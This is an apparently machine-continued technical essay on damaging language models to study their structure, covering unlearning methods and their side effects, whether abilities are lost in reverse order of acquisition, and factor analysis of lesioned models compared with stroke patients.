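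Bullinaria and Chater's objection to small networks also applies less to large language models. Each layer has thousands of neurons, so the effect of a random lesion is much less likely to come from a single neuron. If Bullinaria and Chater's conclusion holds at this scale, a double dissociation would be evidence that the model is not fully distributed.

But their lesions were random, while most lesions in language models target the components that matter most for a task. Targeting can produce a double dissociation even in a model where every neuron contributes to both tasks. For example, a model might have a million neurons whose contributions to tasks A and B are independent, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1, and add up to about 10,000 for each task. Removing the 1,000 neurons that contribute most to A takes away about 3,400 from A, a third of its total, but only about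 10 from B, give or take 32. Removing the 1,000 that contribute most to B does the reverse, so the double dissociation comes from how the researcher chose the neurons.

In that imaginary model, neurons chosen for one grammar task would matter no more than others for a second grammar task. Han and colleagues found that disrupting such neurons did harm other language tasks. Selection alone therefore can't explain their result, and related tasks must rely on some of the same neurons.

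A language model could show a double dissociation between language and reasoning without a sharp boundary between the two. Bullinaria, following Shallice, gives the example of the visual cortex, where damage in different places causes blindness in different parts of the visual field. This is a double dissociation, but the cortex contains a continuous map rather than a set of modules. Researchers could look for something similar by testing damaged language models on tasks ranging from pure grammar to pure logic. If the drop in performance changed gradually across the tasks, that would suggest a continuum, while a sudden jump would suggest separate parts.

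Plaut's and Chater's objections don't depend on the size of the network. A group of neurons that seems to serve grammar might instead serve something that grammar tasks need more than reasoning tasks do, such as keeping track of nearby words. Researchers can test this by varying the type of task and the distance between the relevant words separately, for example with grammar tasks that depend on distant words and reasoning tasks that depend on nearby ones. If lesioning these neurons harmed grammar tasks at both distances and spared reasoning tasks at both, that would be stronger evidence that the neurons serve grammar.

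The influence of training data is harder to rule out, because retraining the largest models is very expensive. Researchers could train small language models with the same design on texts that differ in how often they contain facts, sums or particular grammatical forms. If damage dissociated the same abilities in all of these models, differences in frequency would be an unlikely explanation. If the pattern reversed, as it did when Guest and colleagues changed the training set, it would reflect the training text more than the model's design.

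## What else is lost when chosen knowledge is unlearned

Unlearning uses training to create a lesion, often to remove facts that could help someone build a weapon. The training process, not the developer, determines which weights are damaged. The side effects can show which other abilities depend on the same weights, but only if the training did not itself create the separation between what the model lost and what it kept.

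### The forget set and the retain set

The developer supplies two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains knowledge to protect. Training then looks for weights that make this sum small:

loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still handles the forget set as it did before unlearning, and the retain loss rises when the model gets worse on the retain set. A larger λ better preserves performance on the retain set but usually leaves more of the unwanted knowledge in place.

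Unlearning methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which is the loss applied to the texts to be forgotten. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict those texts badly. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but makes smaller updates as the texts become less likely.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, disturbs the model's internal vectors instead. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced an early form of it, then called CUT, together with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological, chemical and computer weapons. In its later form, RMU uses these two losses:

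forget loss = average of ‖M(x) − c·u‖² over the forget texts

retain loss = average of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖² over the retain texts

M(x) is the vector that a chosen layer produces for text x, M₀(x) is the vector the original model produced there, u is a random vector and c sets its length. Suppose a sentence about viruses originally gives the vector (3, 1) and c·u is (0, 5). The forget loss starts at 9 + 16 = 25 and reaches 0 if training moves the vector to (0, 5), which gives later layers no information about viruses. If the same weight change moves a harmless sentence's vector from (2, 2) to (2, 3), the retain loss rises from 0 to 1.

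The early form pushed the vectors in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, rather than in a random direction, and changed the weights of only three neighbouring layers. In Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. These results suggest a sharp single dissociation, though MMLU's average over 57 subjects can hide a large loss in a few of them.

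### Damage at three distances

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After making the model unlearn each set, they tested it on that set, on other passages about the same topic and on passages about the other nine topics. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent, and include accuracy on a multiple-choice quiz about the passages.

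| Material | Perplexity multiplied by | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Su and colleagues measure selectivity by dividing the logarithm of the rise in perplexity on other material by the logarithm of the rise on the forget set. A lesion would score 0 if it damaged only the forget set and 1 if it damaged other material equally. The averages in the table give about 0.81 for other material on the same topic and 0.54 for other topics, so this lesion was closer to general damage than to selective removal.

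Gradient ascent has no retain loss, which partly explains the spread. With NPO and a third method, perplexity on the forget set rose by only 5–65%. Those methods did less harm elsewhere, but they also removed less, so a fair comparison would use models that had forgotten the same amount. The order of the three distances was the same for every method in both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B.

In Llama, NPO and the third method also produced double dissociations between topics. Whichever topic Su and colleagues chose to unlearn, performance fell more on that topic than on the others. The retain set can't have produced this pattern, because its passages came from the same topic as the forget set. But the lesions were targeted, and targeted lesions can produce a double dissociation between two tasks even in a model with no separate parts for them.

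How much unlearning a fact disrupts other knowledge depends partly on how similar the wording is. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that when a model with about a billion weights unlearned one simple fact, unrelated facts were also disrupted, by around 8% for the more distant ones, while an ordinary sentence about a quiet library was not. The forgetting carried over strongly only to languages with similar words, and weakly to Russian and Portuguese. If the lesion had removed the fact itself, the language of the question should have mattered much less.

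### Closely related knowledge

Li and colleagues found that unlearning also damaged knowledge close to the target. Zephyr-7B kept its accuracy on college biology and college computer science but lost much of its accuracy on virology and computer security, including on introductory material that the researchers had wanted it to keep.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such losses with questions that require written answers. They took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions around them, such as how virology relates to other sciences. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's average grade on 105 of these questions fell from 7.85 to 4.50, and 46% of its answers got the lowest grade, typically because they were incomplete or gibberish. MMLU accuracy fell by only about one percentage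 point.

The written format does not explain the contrast, because MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also requires written answers, and the same model's score there fell only from 7.26 to 6.96. The loss was therefore concentrated on topics close to the forget set.

Ko and colleagues also report that the unlearned model's answers to 98.7% of another group of questions got the lowest grade. They found these questions by training a second model to search for prompts on which the unlearned model failed, and they kept only the worst cases. The result therefore shows that such failures exist well away from the forget set, but not how common they are.

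Removing a fact completely may require removing some related facts too, so not every side effect is a fault in the method. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that had unlearned which architecture firm created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model retained the facts that the firm was known for its work with a certain property company and that this company owned the building, which were enough to infer the missing fact.

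### Reasoning and fluency

Damage to general skills depends heavily on the unlearning method. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods, mostly on Llama-3-8B, and repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Test | Form of answer | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted knowledge (WMDP) | Choice of options | 36% | 32% |
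| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Choice of options | 72% | 76% |
| Mathematics (MathQA) | Choice of options | 51% | 53% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Written solution | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Written text | 14% | 45% |

The two lesions have nearly the same effects in the first three rows but differ in the fourth. There, NPO seems to have destroyed the ability to write a solution, as removing layers sometimes does. The MathQA scores make it unlikely that NPO destroyed mathematical ability itself. A Llama model unlearned with NPO answered a question about viruses by repeating a meaningless string.

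Unlearning can also damage models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that both RMU and NPO substantially lowered scores on two mathematics tests and on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions. After NPO, all three scores were zero. The zero on GPQA Diamond means that the model no longer gave usable answers, because a model that had lost only its knowledge of science would still score about 25% by guessing among the four options.

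Side effects also accumulate when a model unlearns several sets of facts in sequence. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model that unlearned five sets in sequence lost more of its general ability than models that each unlearned one set, even though the experiment matched how much they forgot. Each removal also weakened the memory of facts due for removal later, so the usual amount of training was then more than needed.

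### What the retain set does to the result

Unlearning trains a model to lose the forget set and keep the retain set, whereas pruning to a given sparsity does not target any particular ability. If this training succeeds, it shows that some nearby setting of the weights allows one without the other. It does not show that the intact model kept the two apart, because a model with a single store for both could learn to recognise the forget texts and scramble its response to them.

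An experiment by Ko and colleagues shows how much the retain set matters. They used TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, as the retain set for a version of Mistral-7B. After unlearning with one method, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.0% to 60.7%, but accuracy on easy science questions outside the retain set fell from 79.9% to 69.2%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.7 to 5.1. A researcher who tested only TruthfulQA would have concluded that the lesion spared general knowledge.

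Ko and colleagues then added many of the failed questions to the retain set and ran the unlearning again. They did this three times. The average grade on questions near the forget set went from 3.5 to 6.1, then to 2.4, then to 4.7. After every round, a new search found other questions on which the model failed almost completely.

Losing knowledge that the retain set covers is more informative than keeping it. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as their retain set, so the loss of introductory virology could mean that it shares weights with the unwanted knowledge, or only that the retain set didn't cover it. They had also prepared a retain set of harmless biology, but found that unlearning worked better with text quite different from the forget set, because training on similar text could restore the unwanted knowledge. This finding favours the shared-weights explanation. A stronger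 test would include half of introductory virology in the retain set and measure the loss on the other half.

Many experiments also make it easier to separate the chosen knowledge from the rest, because they teach a model invented facts and then remove them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, points out that restoring the weights from before that extra teaching would remove the facts without losing other knowledge. It proves that, under certain assumptions, removing knowledge from the original training must also remove some other knowledge. In its experiments, such knowledge also faded more slowly than the added facts.

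### Removing memorised text without a retain set

Merullo and colleagues avoided most of this problem when they removed low-curvature weight directions from OLMo-2. They used memorised passages to choose which three layers to edit, but they did not train the model to retain anything in particular.

To find the directions in a weight matrix, the researchers measured the main patterns in its inputs and in the gradients at its outputs. If a_j is the strength of input pattern j and g_i is the strength of gradient pattern i, the direction linking them has a curvature of roughly g_i × a_j. They kept the directions with the highest products until those products made up 60% of the total. For example, if the gradient strengths are 4 and 1 and the input strengths are 3 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first direction alone reaches 60%, so the other three are removed.

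Arithmetic declined more than fact recall, and logical reasoning hardly declined at all. Within the MMLU-Pro benchmark, accuracy likewise fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on mathematics but stayed at about 26% on computer science. Nobody had trained the model to lose arithmetic and keep logic, so we can learn more about the intact model from this single dissociation than from one produced by a retain set.

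Before removing the low-curvature directions, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of problem activated them. Simple sums activated them relatively strongly and logic problems did not, which matches the order of the losses. This is evidence against arithmetic simply being more fragile under any damage, though that remains possible. The measurement does not show whether the model had memorised the sums or calculates them.

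They also compared their lesion with BalancedSubnet, which uses a forget set and a retain set to learn which weights to switch off. The table shows how often the model still reproduced memorised text exactly.

| Model | New passages from the training text | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Low-curvature directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

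Both lesions nearly stopped recitation of passages like those in the forget set. The quotations were a different kind of text, and BalancedSubnet left most of them intact. It had learned to separate one kind of memorised passage from ordinary text, so it did not remove memorisation in general.

### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

Like a pruned model, an unlearned one may still hold answers that it no longer produces, and several findings suggest that many do. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, describes a comparison of how models represented three kinds of text after gradient ascent. Text from the retain set and text the models had never seen produced similar vectors, while text from the forget set produced very different ones. A model that had lost the forget set should treat it like unseen text, but these models seem to have learned to recognise it as a signal to stop answering.

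The failures of unlearned models fit this account. *REDaCT* (2026) tested R²MU, a version of RMU for reasoning models, and found that the model's reasoning collapsed on at least 95% of forget-set prompts, typically into repeated words with no final answer. Missing knowledge alone would not cause this, since a model can write a fluent wrong answer about something it never learned.

The evidence on whether unlearning removes knowledge is mixed. When Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the activations of their unlearned models, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. This rules out the most easily readable traces, but the knowledge could remain in another form. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) therefore classifies forgetting by whether it is reversible as well as by how much else it damages. Merullo and colleagues likewise do not claim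 to have removed memories completely. If a lesion only blocks an answer, its side effects show what else uses the blocked path but give little evidence of where the model stores the fact.

Models trained without the relevant text provide a useful comparison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering documents related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents, and they repeated some of the rest so that every model trained on the same amount of text. The filtered models did poorly on the unwanted knowledge and scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without the alternatives. The researchers found no loss in commonsense, reading or academic subjects outside biology.

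They then asked 1,000 questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models lacked the facts but could use them when the passage supplied them. Models treated with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that redirects the internal vectors, did badly even with the passage. Filtering therefore removed fact recall but spared the use of information in the prompt, as moderate pruning tends to do, while circuit breaking impaired both for that topic. Questions with passages are thus a good test of any unlearned model. If it fails them on the forgotten topic but passes them on others, unlearning has impaired more than its recall of facts.

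The effects of filtering were also more durable than those of RMU in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), and the gap grew with model size. One would expect this if RMU mostly suppresses knowledge that filtering prevents a model from learning.

However, a filtered model is trained separately, so the comparison shows only that the other abilities can develop without the missing knowledge. It doesn't show that an ordinary model stores the two separately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to combine the approaches. The researchers train a model on Wikipedia so that knowledge of biology collects in weights set aside for it, then delete those weights. The loss was about as durable as the loss from strict filtering. Because the researchers know which weights hold the biology, such a model could also be used to test the lesion methods used elsewhere. A method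 that can't find this built-in module is unlikely to find one in an ordinary model.

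## Whether abilities are lost in reverse order of appearance

Developers who prune or quantize a model usually don't choose which abilities it loses, but the order in which it acquired them may help predict the losses. One hypothesis is that damage removes abilities in reverse order of appearance, starting with the most recent.

In 1881 the French psychologist Théodule Ribot proposed that in diseases of memory, the most recently acquired functions degenerate first. Psychologists now use "Ribot's law" mainly for the narrower claim that old memories survive an injury better than recent ones. Electroconvulsive therapy, for example, impaired patients' recent memories but not those at least four years old.

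The linguist Roman Jakobson made a similar claim about speech sounds in 1941. According to *Roman Jakobson’s Kindersprache, Aphasie und allgemeine Lautgesetze (1941) and Alf Sommerfelt* (2011), Jakobson held that children master broad contrasts between sounds before finer ones, and that people with aphasia lose the finer contrasts first. Neither rule holds in every case. Some patients with memory loss do not show Ribot's pattern, and some researchers deny that adult aphasia mirrors childhood language learning.

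A common explanation of Ribot's law would not apply to language models. The explanation is that a new memory depends on the hippocampus at first and becomes independent of it as connections within the cortex grow stronger. A language model has no such temporary store, so if it first loses the abilities it learned last, there must be another reason.

### Two orders of appearance

Abilities can appear as models get larger or as a single model is trained. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large models have, which suggests ranking tasks by the smallest model that can do them. Researchers can also rank tasks by the first checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that can do them.

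The order in which abilities appear during training need not match the order in which they appear as models get larger. A skill that takes many examples to learn but few weights to store would appear late in training, but even small models would have it by the end of training.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used training checkpoints to measure the order in which models with 410 million to 13 billion weights learned 91 simple tasks. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings of letters and finding facts in a passage. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic later still. The order was similar even in models trained on different data, with a rank correlation between pairs of models that averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

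Some of these tasks combine simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". If a model does the combined task by doing its parts, it can't do the combined task before learning all the parts or after losing one of them. This dependence alone would produce loss in reverse order. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts, but in the other 22 it appeared before at least one of them. Models may therefore not always build these tasks from the parts a person would expect.

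### Why early learning and resistance to damage go together

Bullinaria's simulations give a reason to expect reverse order. Every training example adjusts weights that other examples also use. When a partly trained reading network is trained further on "dint", its error on "tint" also falls, because both words require the same weight changes, whereas further training on "pint" raises the error on "tint". A network therefore learns regular items sooner because training on one improves the others, and it learns frequent items sooner because the changes they require are made more often.

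To study the effects of damage, Bullinaria trained a network on regular and irregular items, with half of each kind appearing 20 times as often as the other half. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs, and its answer counts as correct once the total is at least 2.2 in the right direction. The totals keep growing with further training, so the items learned first tend to be furthest past the threshold when training stops. Removing connections pulls all the totals back towards zero, and the items closest to the threshold fail first.

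Suppose the total is 11 for a frequent regular item and 4.4 for a rare irregular one. In a large network, removing a random share of the connections shrinks every total by roughly that share. The rare item fails when half the connections are gone, and the frequent one only when 80% are.

On this account, frequency and consistency cause both early learning and resistance to damage, so learning something early does not itself protect it. In 1993, for example, Marchman trained a network on English past tenses, with irregular verbs appearing up to 15 times as often as regular ones. The network learned the irregular verbs quickly and kept them after damage, the opposite of the usual advantage for regular items. Bullinaria attributes both results to frequency.

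The link between learning and loss can also break, since frequent irregular items and rare regular ones can change places as a lesion grows.

The mechanism also may not extend fully to language models, where longer training can make the whole model more fragile. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that in models with 60 million weights, four-bit quantization raised prediction error much more after training on very large amounts of text. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that the learning rate also matters. These results concern overall error, so they don't show whether the abilities learned first still survive damage best. They do mean that a test of the hypothesis should damage a single checkpoint, because lesions to different checkpoints would mix the order of loss with changes in general fragility.

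### What studies of language models have measured

No published study seems to have ranked the same abilities of a language model both by when they appear and by when damage removes them. An early experiment, *Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), quantized LLaMA models with GPTQ and tested abilities that researchers then regarded as emergent, but it could not reveal an order. The results for the model with 30 billion weights are below.

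| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples in the prompt | 58.4% | 57.3% | 26.1% |
| BBH (varied hard tasks), three examples | 39.4% | 40.2% | 25.3% |
| GSM8K, step-by-step mathematics | 34.7% | 35.4% | 0.2% |

All the abilities tested survived four-bit quantization and collapsed at two bits. The experiment did not test three-bit quantization, where the abilities might have failed one after another. Its only early-appearing task for comparison was predicting ordinary text.

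*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) provides the best evidence on the order of loss. Wang and Bagci damaged eight models in seven ways, four of them random, and tested the models on 16 tasks with short answers. Within a model, any two kinds of random damage made the tasks fail in nearly the same order, with a median correlation of 0.90. The order under pruning and quantization correlated with the order under random damage at 0.875. If the order of loss were not this stable, the order in which abilities appear could predict little about it.

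Wang and Bagci's results also fit Bullinaria's mechanism. The two researchers measured how strongly the intact model preferred the right answer to the best wrong one, a margin that resembles the distance from the threshold in Bullinaria's network. Tasks with small margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin was usually a better predictor of when a task would fail than the intact model's accuracy was. Among the capitals that an intact model could name, those that rarely appeared with their country in a large collection of web text also tended to disappear first.

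The order is less stable for tasks that need more than a short answer, and long tasks such as writing code often changed position from one kind of damage to another. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, pruned and quantized 12 models and found no fixed order among mathematics, code and question answering. They measured the rise in prediction error on reference answers, not accuracy, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports close agreement between four model families after layer removal, but mainly because mathematics and function calling (writing commands for other software) collapsed in all of them. The order of the other abilities depended on the family.

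Comparing the order in which abilities are lost with the order in which they appear gives a rough, indirect test. Multi-step arithmetic appears late in Liu and colleagues' checkpoints, and in Wang and Bagci's models, sums became more fragile with each additional number. The ability to find facts in a passage appears before world knowledge, and pruning usually impairs recall from memory before it impairs the use of a passage. Jin and colleagues saw the same order when they compared smaller models with larger ones.

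Knowledge of capitals may be an exception to reverse-order loss. World knowledge appears after copying and logic, so it should be lost before them, but the capitals of well-known countries survived longest in Wang and Bagci's experiments. However, the studies of appearance and loss used different models and prompts, and famous capitals may well appear earlier than most world knowledge.

Two other experiments measured both learning and loss, but for single examples rather than whole abilities, and the loss came from further training. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice tasks, made it forget them by training it on random answers, and then taught it the tasks again. Within a task, the questions it learned first were typically the last it forgot. The relation was weak but consistent. Hacohen and Tuytelaars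 (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found a strong relation of this kind in image classifiers later trained on new tasks.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) came closer in method, using 37 public checkpoints of a model with about a billion weights. The study trained simple classifiers to read properties of a sentence from the model's activations, such as whether it describes something immoral. It recorded when each property became readable and how much noise some of the classifiers could tolerate. But it added noise only to the classifiers' inputs and did not damage the model, so the results don't show which abilities the model would have lost.

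### How to test the hypothesis

A direct test needs a model with public checkpoints, such as one from the OLMo or Pythia families, and a set of tasks that the finished model does well. Researchers would correct every score for guessing and use one answer format throughout. They would record the checkpoint at which the model reaches half its full score on each task, then prune the finished model in steps and record the sparsity at which each score falls back to half.

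| Task | Training text at half score (billion tokens) | Sparsity at half score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 5 | 75% |
| Finding a fact in a passage | 20 | 65% |
| Naming a capital | 60 | 70% |
| Adding two numbers | 150 | 55% |
| Adding four numbers | 400 | 45% |

Five tasks form ten pairs. In nine of them, the task that appeared later fails at a lower sparsity, as the hypothesis predicts. The exception is the pair of passages and capitals. Kendall's tau summarises the agreement:

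τ = (pairs in the predicted order − pairs out of it) / all pairs = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8

If appearance and loss were unrelated, all 120 possible orders of loss for the five tasks would be equally likely. One of them matches the prediction perfectly, and four have a single pair out of place. The chance of at most one misplaced pair is therefore 5/120, or 0.042, which is a one-sided p-value because the hypothesis predicts the direction. With two misplaced pairs, tau would be 0.6 and p would rise to 14/120, or 0.117, so a study with five tasks can have only one misplaced pair and still reach p < 0.05. Similar tasks, such as the two kinds of addition, also tend to appear and fail together, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. More tasks, of more varied kinds, would help with both problems.

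"Half the full score" can be a misleading threshold when the full score is low. Liu and colleagues found that the order of appearance was similar across models when they used a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy, but much less similar when they used a fraction of each model's best score. A model that peaks at 10% on a task reaches half of that very early, without being able to do the task usefully. Requiring a high full score on every task avoids most of this problem.

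The same test can be run across model sizes by damaging the largest model in a family. This version is weaker because most families have only a few sizes and each model comes from a separate training run.

### Why exceptions are the better evidence

Tasks that share all their machinery could still fail in exactly the reverse of the order in which they were learned, because a single scale of difficulty predicts that order. Suppose one resource sets every score, and copying reaches half its full score when the resource is at 0.2, capitals at 0.5 and addition at 0.7. As training raises the resource from zero, the model acquires copying, then capitals, then addition. As damage lowers it again, addition fails first and copying last.

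Separate abilities could also be lost in reverse order of appearance. If a model had one part for history and another for arithmetic, and each part learned rare material late and held it weakly, the order of loss could mirror the order of learning. A perfect reversal therefore favours a single scale at most slightly, because a single scale guarantees that order.

An exception to the reverse order is harder to explain with a single scale. In the invented example, a checkpoint at 40 billion tokens is above half its full score on passages and below half on capitals, while a copy of the finished model pruned to 67% sparsity shows the opposite pattern. Each does better than the other on one task, which cannot happen if scores on both tasks improve with a single resource.

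That would still not prove that passages and capitals depend on separate parts of the model, because frequent and regular items changed places in Bullinaria's simulations even though the network had no modules. An exception may also be noise, especially when the two tasks fail at similar levels of sparsity, so researchers should look for it again with new questions and other kinds of random damage. Wang and Bagci's tasks failed in almost the same order under different kinds of random lesions, so a real exception among short-answer tasks should appear under most kinds.

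## Factor analysis of many damaged copies of one model

Comparing tasks two at a time can show that one scale does not explain how a model fails, but it cannot show how many scales are needed. To estimate that number, a researcher could make several hundred damaged copies of one model, give every copy the same tasks, and factor-analyse the table of scores, with a row for each copy and a column for each task.

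In the tables that Krakauer and others have analysed, each row is a different model, so scores can correlate because some models are larger or newer. Damaged copies of one model start from the same weights, so apart from chance in the tests, their scores can correlate only because some lesions harm several tasks at once. The result of the factor analysis therefore depends on which lesions the researcher makes as well as on how the model works.

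### How the choice of lesions shapes the correlations

A model with four completely separate modules, for language, arithmetic, history and spatial reasoning, would still have correlated scores across its damaged copies if some lesions were larger than others.

Let a copy's loss in domain k be

loss_k = S + D_k

Here S is the amount the copy loses in every domain, and D_k is the amount it loses in domain k alone. If these amounts vary independently and each have a variance of 1, each loss has a variance of 2. The losses in any two domains share only S, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Factor analysis would find a general factor with a loading of 0.71 on every domain, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. But the model has no general ability, and the factor appears only because some copies received more damage than others.

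Now suppose that every lesion removes exactly 100 neurons, chosen at random from the four modules, which are equal in size. Each module loses 25 neurons on average, but if one loses 35, the other three can lose only 65 between them. With K modules, the losses always add up to the same total, so their sum has a variance of zero. If each loss has a variance of σ² and any two losses correlate at ρ, then

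Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ² = 0

so ρ = −1/(K − 1), which is −0.33 for four modules. The general factor has disappeared, although the model is the same.

In most collections of lesions, the amount of damage would vary somewhat. The table shows how two modules' losses correlate when the number of neurons removed varies around an average of 100.

| Standard deviation of the number removed | Correlation between two modules |
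|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.86 |

A researcher who saw only the last correlation could easily conclude that the model had one general ability.

Lesions can also produce a factor when they damage neighbouring parts together. If the language and history modules happened to occupy the same layers, removing whole layers would make both abilities fail. Factor analysis would then group the two abilities, even though neither depends on the other.

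### Factor analyses of patients

Strokes create this problem because they do not damage the brain at random. *Post-stroke cognitive impairment* notes that a patient rarely has only one cognitive deficit. *A low-dimensional structure of neurological impairment in stroke* reports that three components explained about half of the variation in deficits among 237 people after a first stroke. One component combined a failure to notice things on the right with problems in language, calculation, skilled movement and memory. Another combined weakness on the left side of the body with visual and spatial problems. The third was weakness on the right side of the body.

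The right half of the brain controls the left side of the body and is also important for spatial attention, so one stroke there can impair both. Finding the two impairments together doesn't show that people use their visual abilities to move their left arm. The three components matched those from another group of patients who took a much longer set of tests, but repeating a factor analysis on new patients doesn't rule out this kind of artefact, because their strokes tend to fall in the same places.

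Bowren, Adolphs and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Lesion-Behavior Mapping of General Cognitive Ability and Its Psychometric Constituents*, analysed 402 patients with focal brain lesions. They could separate the general factor, g, from other abilities but not from working memory, the ability to hold and control information in the mind. Low g was most closely associated with damage to a site deep in the left side of the brain, where several white matter tracts (bundles of fibres that connect distant brain regions) converge.

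They then used the location of the damage to predict g in 101 new stroke patients. The predictions correlated at 0.42 with the patients' actual g, accounting for about 18% of the variance. This is evidence that g depends partly on where the damage is. However, damage where many tracts converge could also impair several separate abilities by disconnecting the regions they depend on, so the site need not contain a general ability.

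Sozer and colleagues examined how g affects lesion maps of more specific abilities, such as language and memory. They analysed their patients' scores on 23 tests in two ways. In the first, the score for each ability still included whatever the tests had in common. In the second, they used a bifactor model to separate g from the specific abilities. They then mapped which lesions went with low scores.

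Two patients had low scores for visuospatial ability when the scores included g. One had damage in the right half of the brain, and this patient's score stayed low after the researchers separated out g. The other had damage in a region on the left associated with g. This patient's visuospatial ability was intact, and low g explained the poor score.

Across all the patients, the maps for different abilities resembled one another less after Sozer and colleagues separated out g. Some of this change is unsurprising, because a bifactor model makes the specific abilities statistically independent, and independent scores tend to have less similar maps. The map for verbal memory is more persuasive because it shrank to an area around the inner part of the left temporal lobe, which researchers have long associated with memory.

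Adjusting for lesion size did not produce a similar change, so g did not just reflect how much tissue a patient had lost, although lesion size is a poor measure of severity. Sozer and colleagues also corrected the scores for characteristics such as age and education, but some of the variation in g probably predates the injury.

### The closest experiments on language models

No published study seems to have factor-analysed the scores of many damaged copies of one language model. Wang and Bagci came closest. They tested whether a single dimension could describe each model's losses across all their tasks, which they gave in four answer formats. Their formula is

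c = exp(−n × h)

Here c is the share of the intact score that remains after correcting for guessing, h is the strength of the damage, and n is the fragility of a particular task in a particular format. When h is 1, a task with an n of 0.5 keeps 61% of its score and one with an n of 2 keeps 14%. Taking logarithms gives −ln(c) = n × h, which has the same form as a general factor multiplied by a loading.

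The formula explained 72–82% of the variance in each model across seven kinds of damage, using one fragility for each combination of task and format. When Wang and Bagci fitted each kind of damage separately, the typical figure rose to 84–91%. Some improvement was inevitable because the separate fits had more adjustable parameters.

This is weak evidence for a general ability. Wang and Bagci chose damage that ranged from slight to almost complete, so one dimension was bound to explain much of the variance. Before fitting the formula, they also averaged copies that had received the same kind and amount of random damage in different places. The accuracy of two such copies on the same task typically differed by about 12 percentage points. A factor analysis would need these differences to show whether a copy that does unusually badly at one arithmetic task also does badly at others.

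Some combinations of task and format may also be consistently more or less fragile than the task and format separately would predict. Wang and Bagci estimated the overall fragility of each task and each format, then examined the variation that remained for particular combinations. These remainders correlated at 0.49 across kinds of damage. The result was inconclusive because the researchers had decided in advance to accept the pattern as stable at 0.6 and reject it at 0.3.

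Most of their lesions affected the whole model. When they instead removed neighbouring layers near the end, only three models had enough usable tasks to compare the order in which tasks failed with the order under random noise. The correlation between the two orders was about 0.53 in two models and −0.04 in the third, Qwen2.5-7B. In the first two, the orders under different kinds of random damage had correlated at about 0.87. A table with many focal lesions would therefore probably need more than one dimension.

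Roll and colleagues made a more suitable collection of focal lesions for *Artificial Aphasias*, but they scored aphasia symptoms rather than a range of abilities. They distinguished the total number of symptoms, which resembles severity, from the mix of symptoms.

Lesions to feed-forward matrices produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, compared with 56.8% for attention matrices. Feed-forward lesions more often led to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention lesions led to relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. Roll and colleagues calculated the Euclidean distance between the two sets of symptom rates, which was 3.7 percentage points overall and 8.1 when the lesion zeroed a whole matrix.

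The gap remained among lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so severity does not explain it. But the gap was small, and the components differed mainly in how many symptoms their lesions caused.

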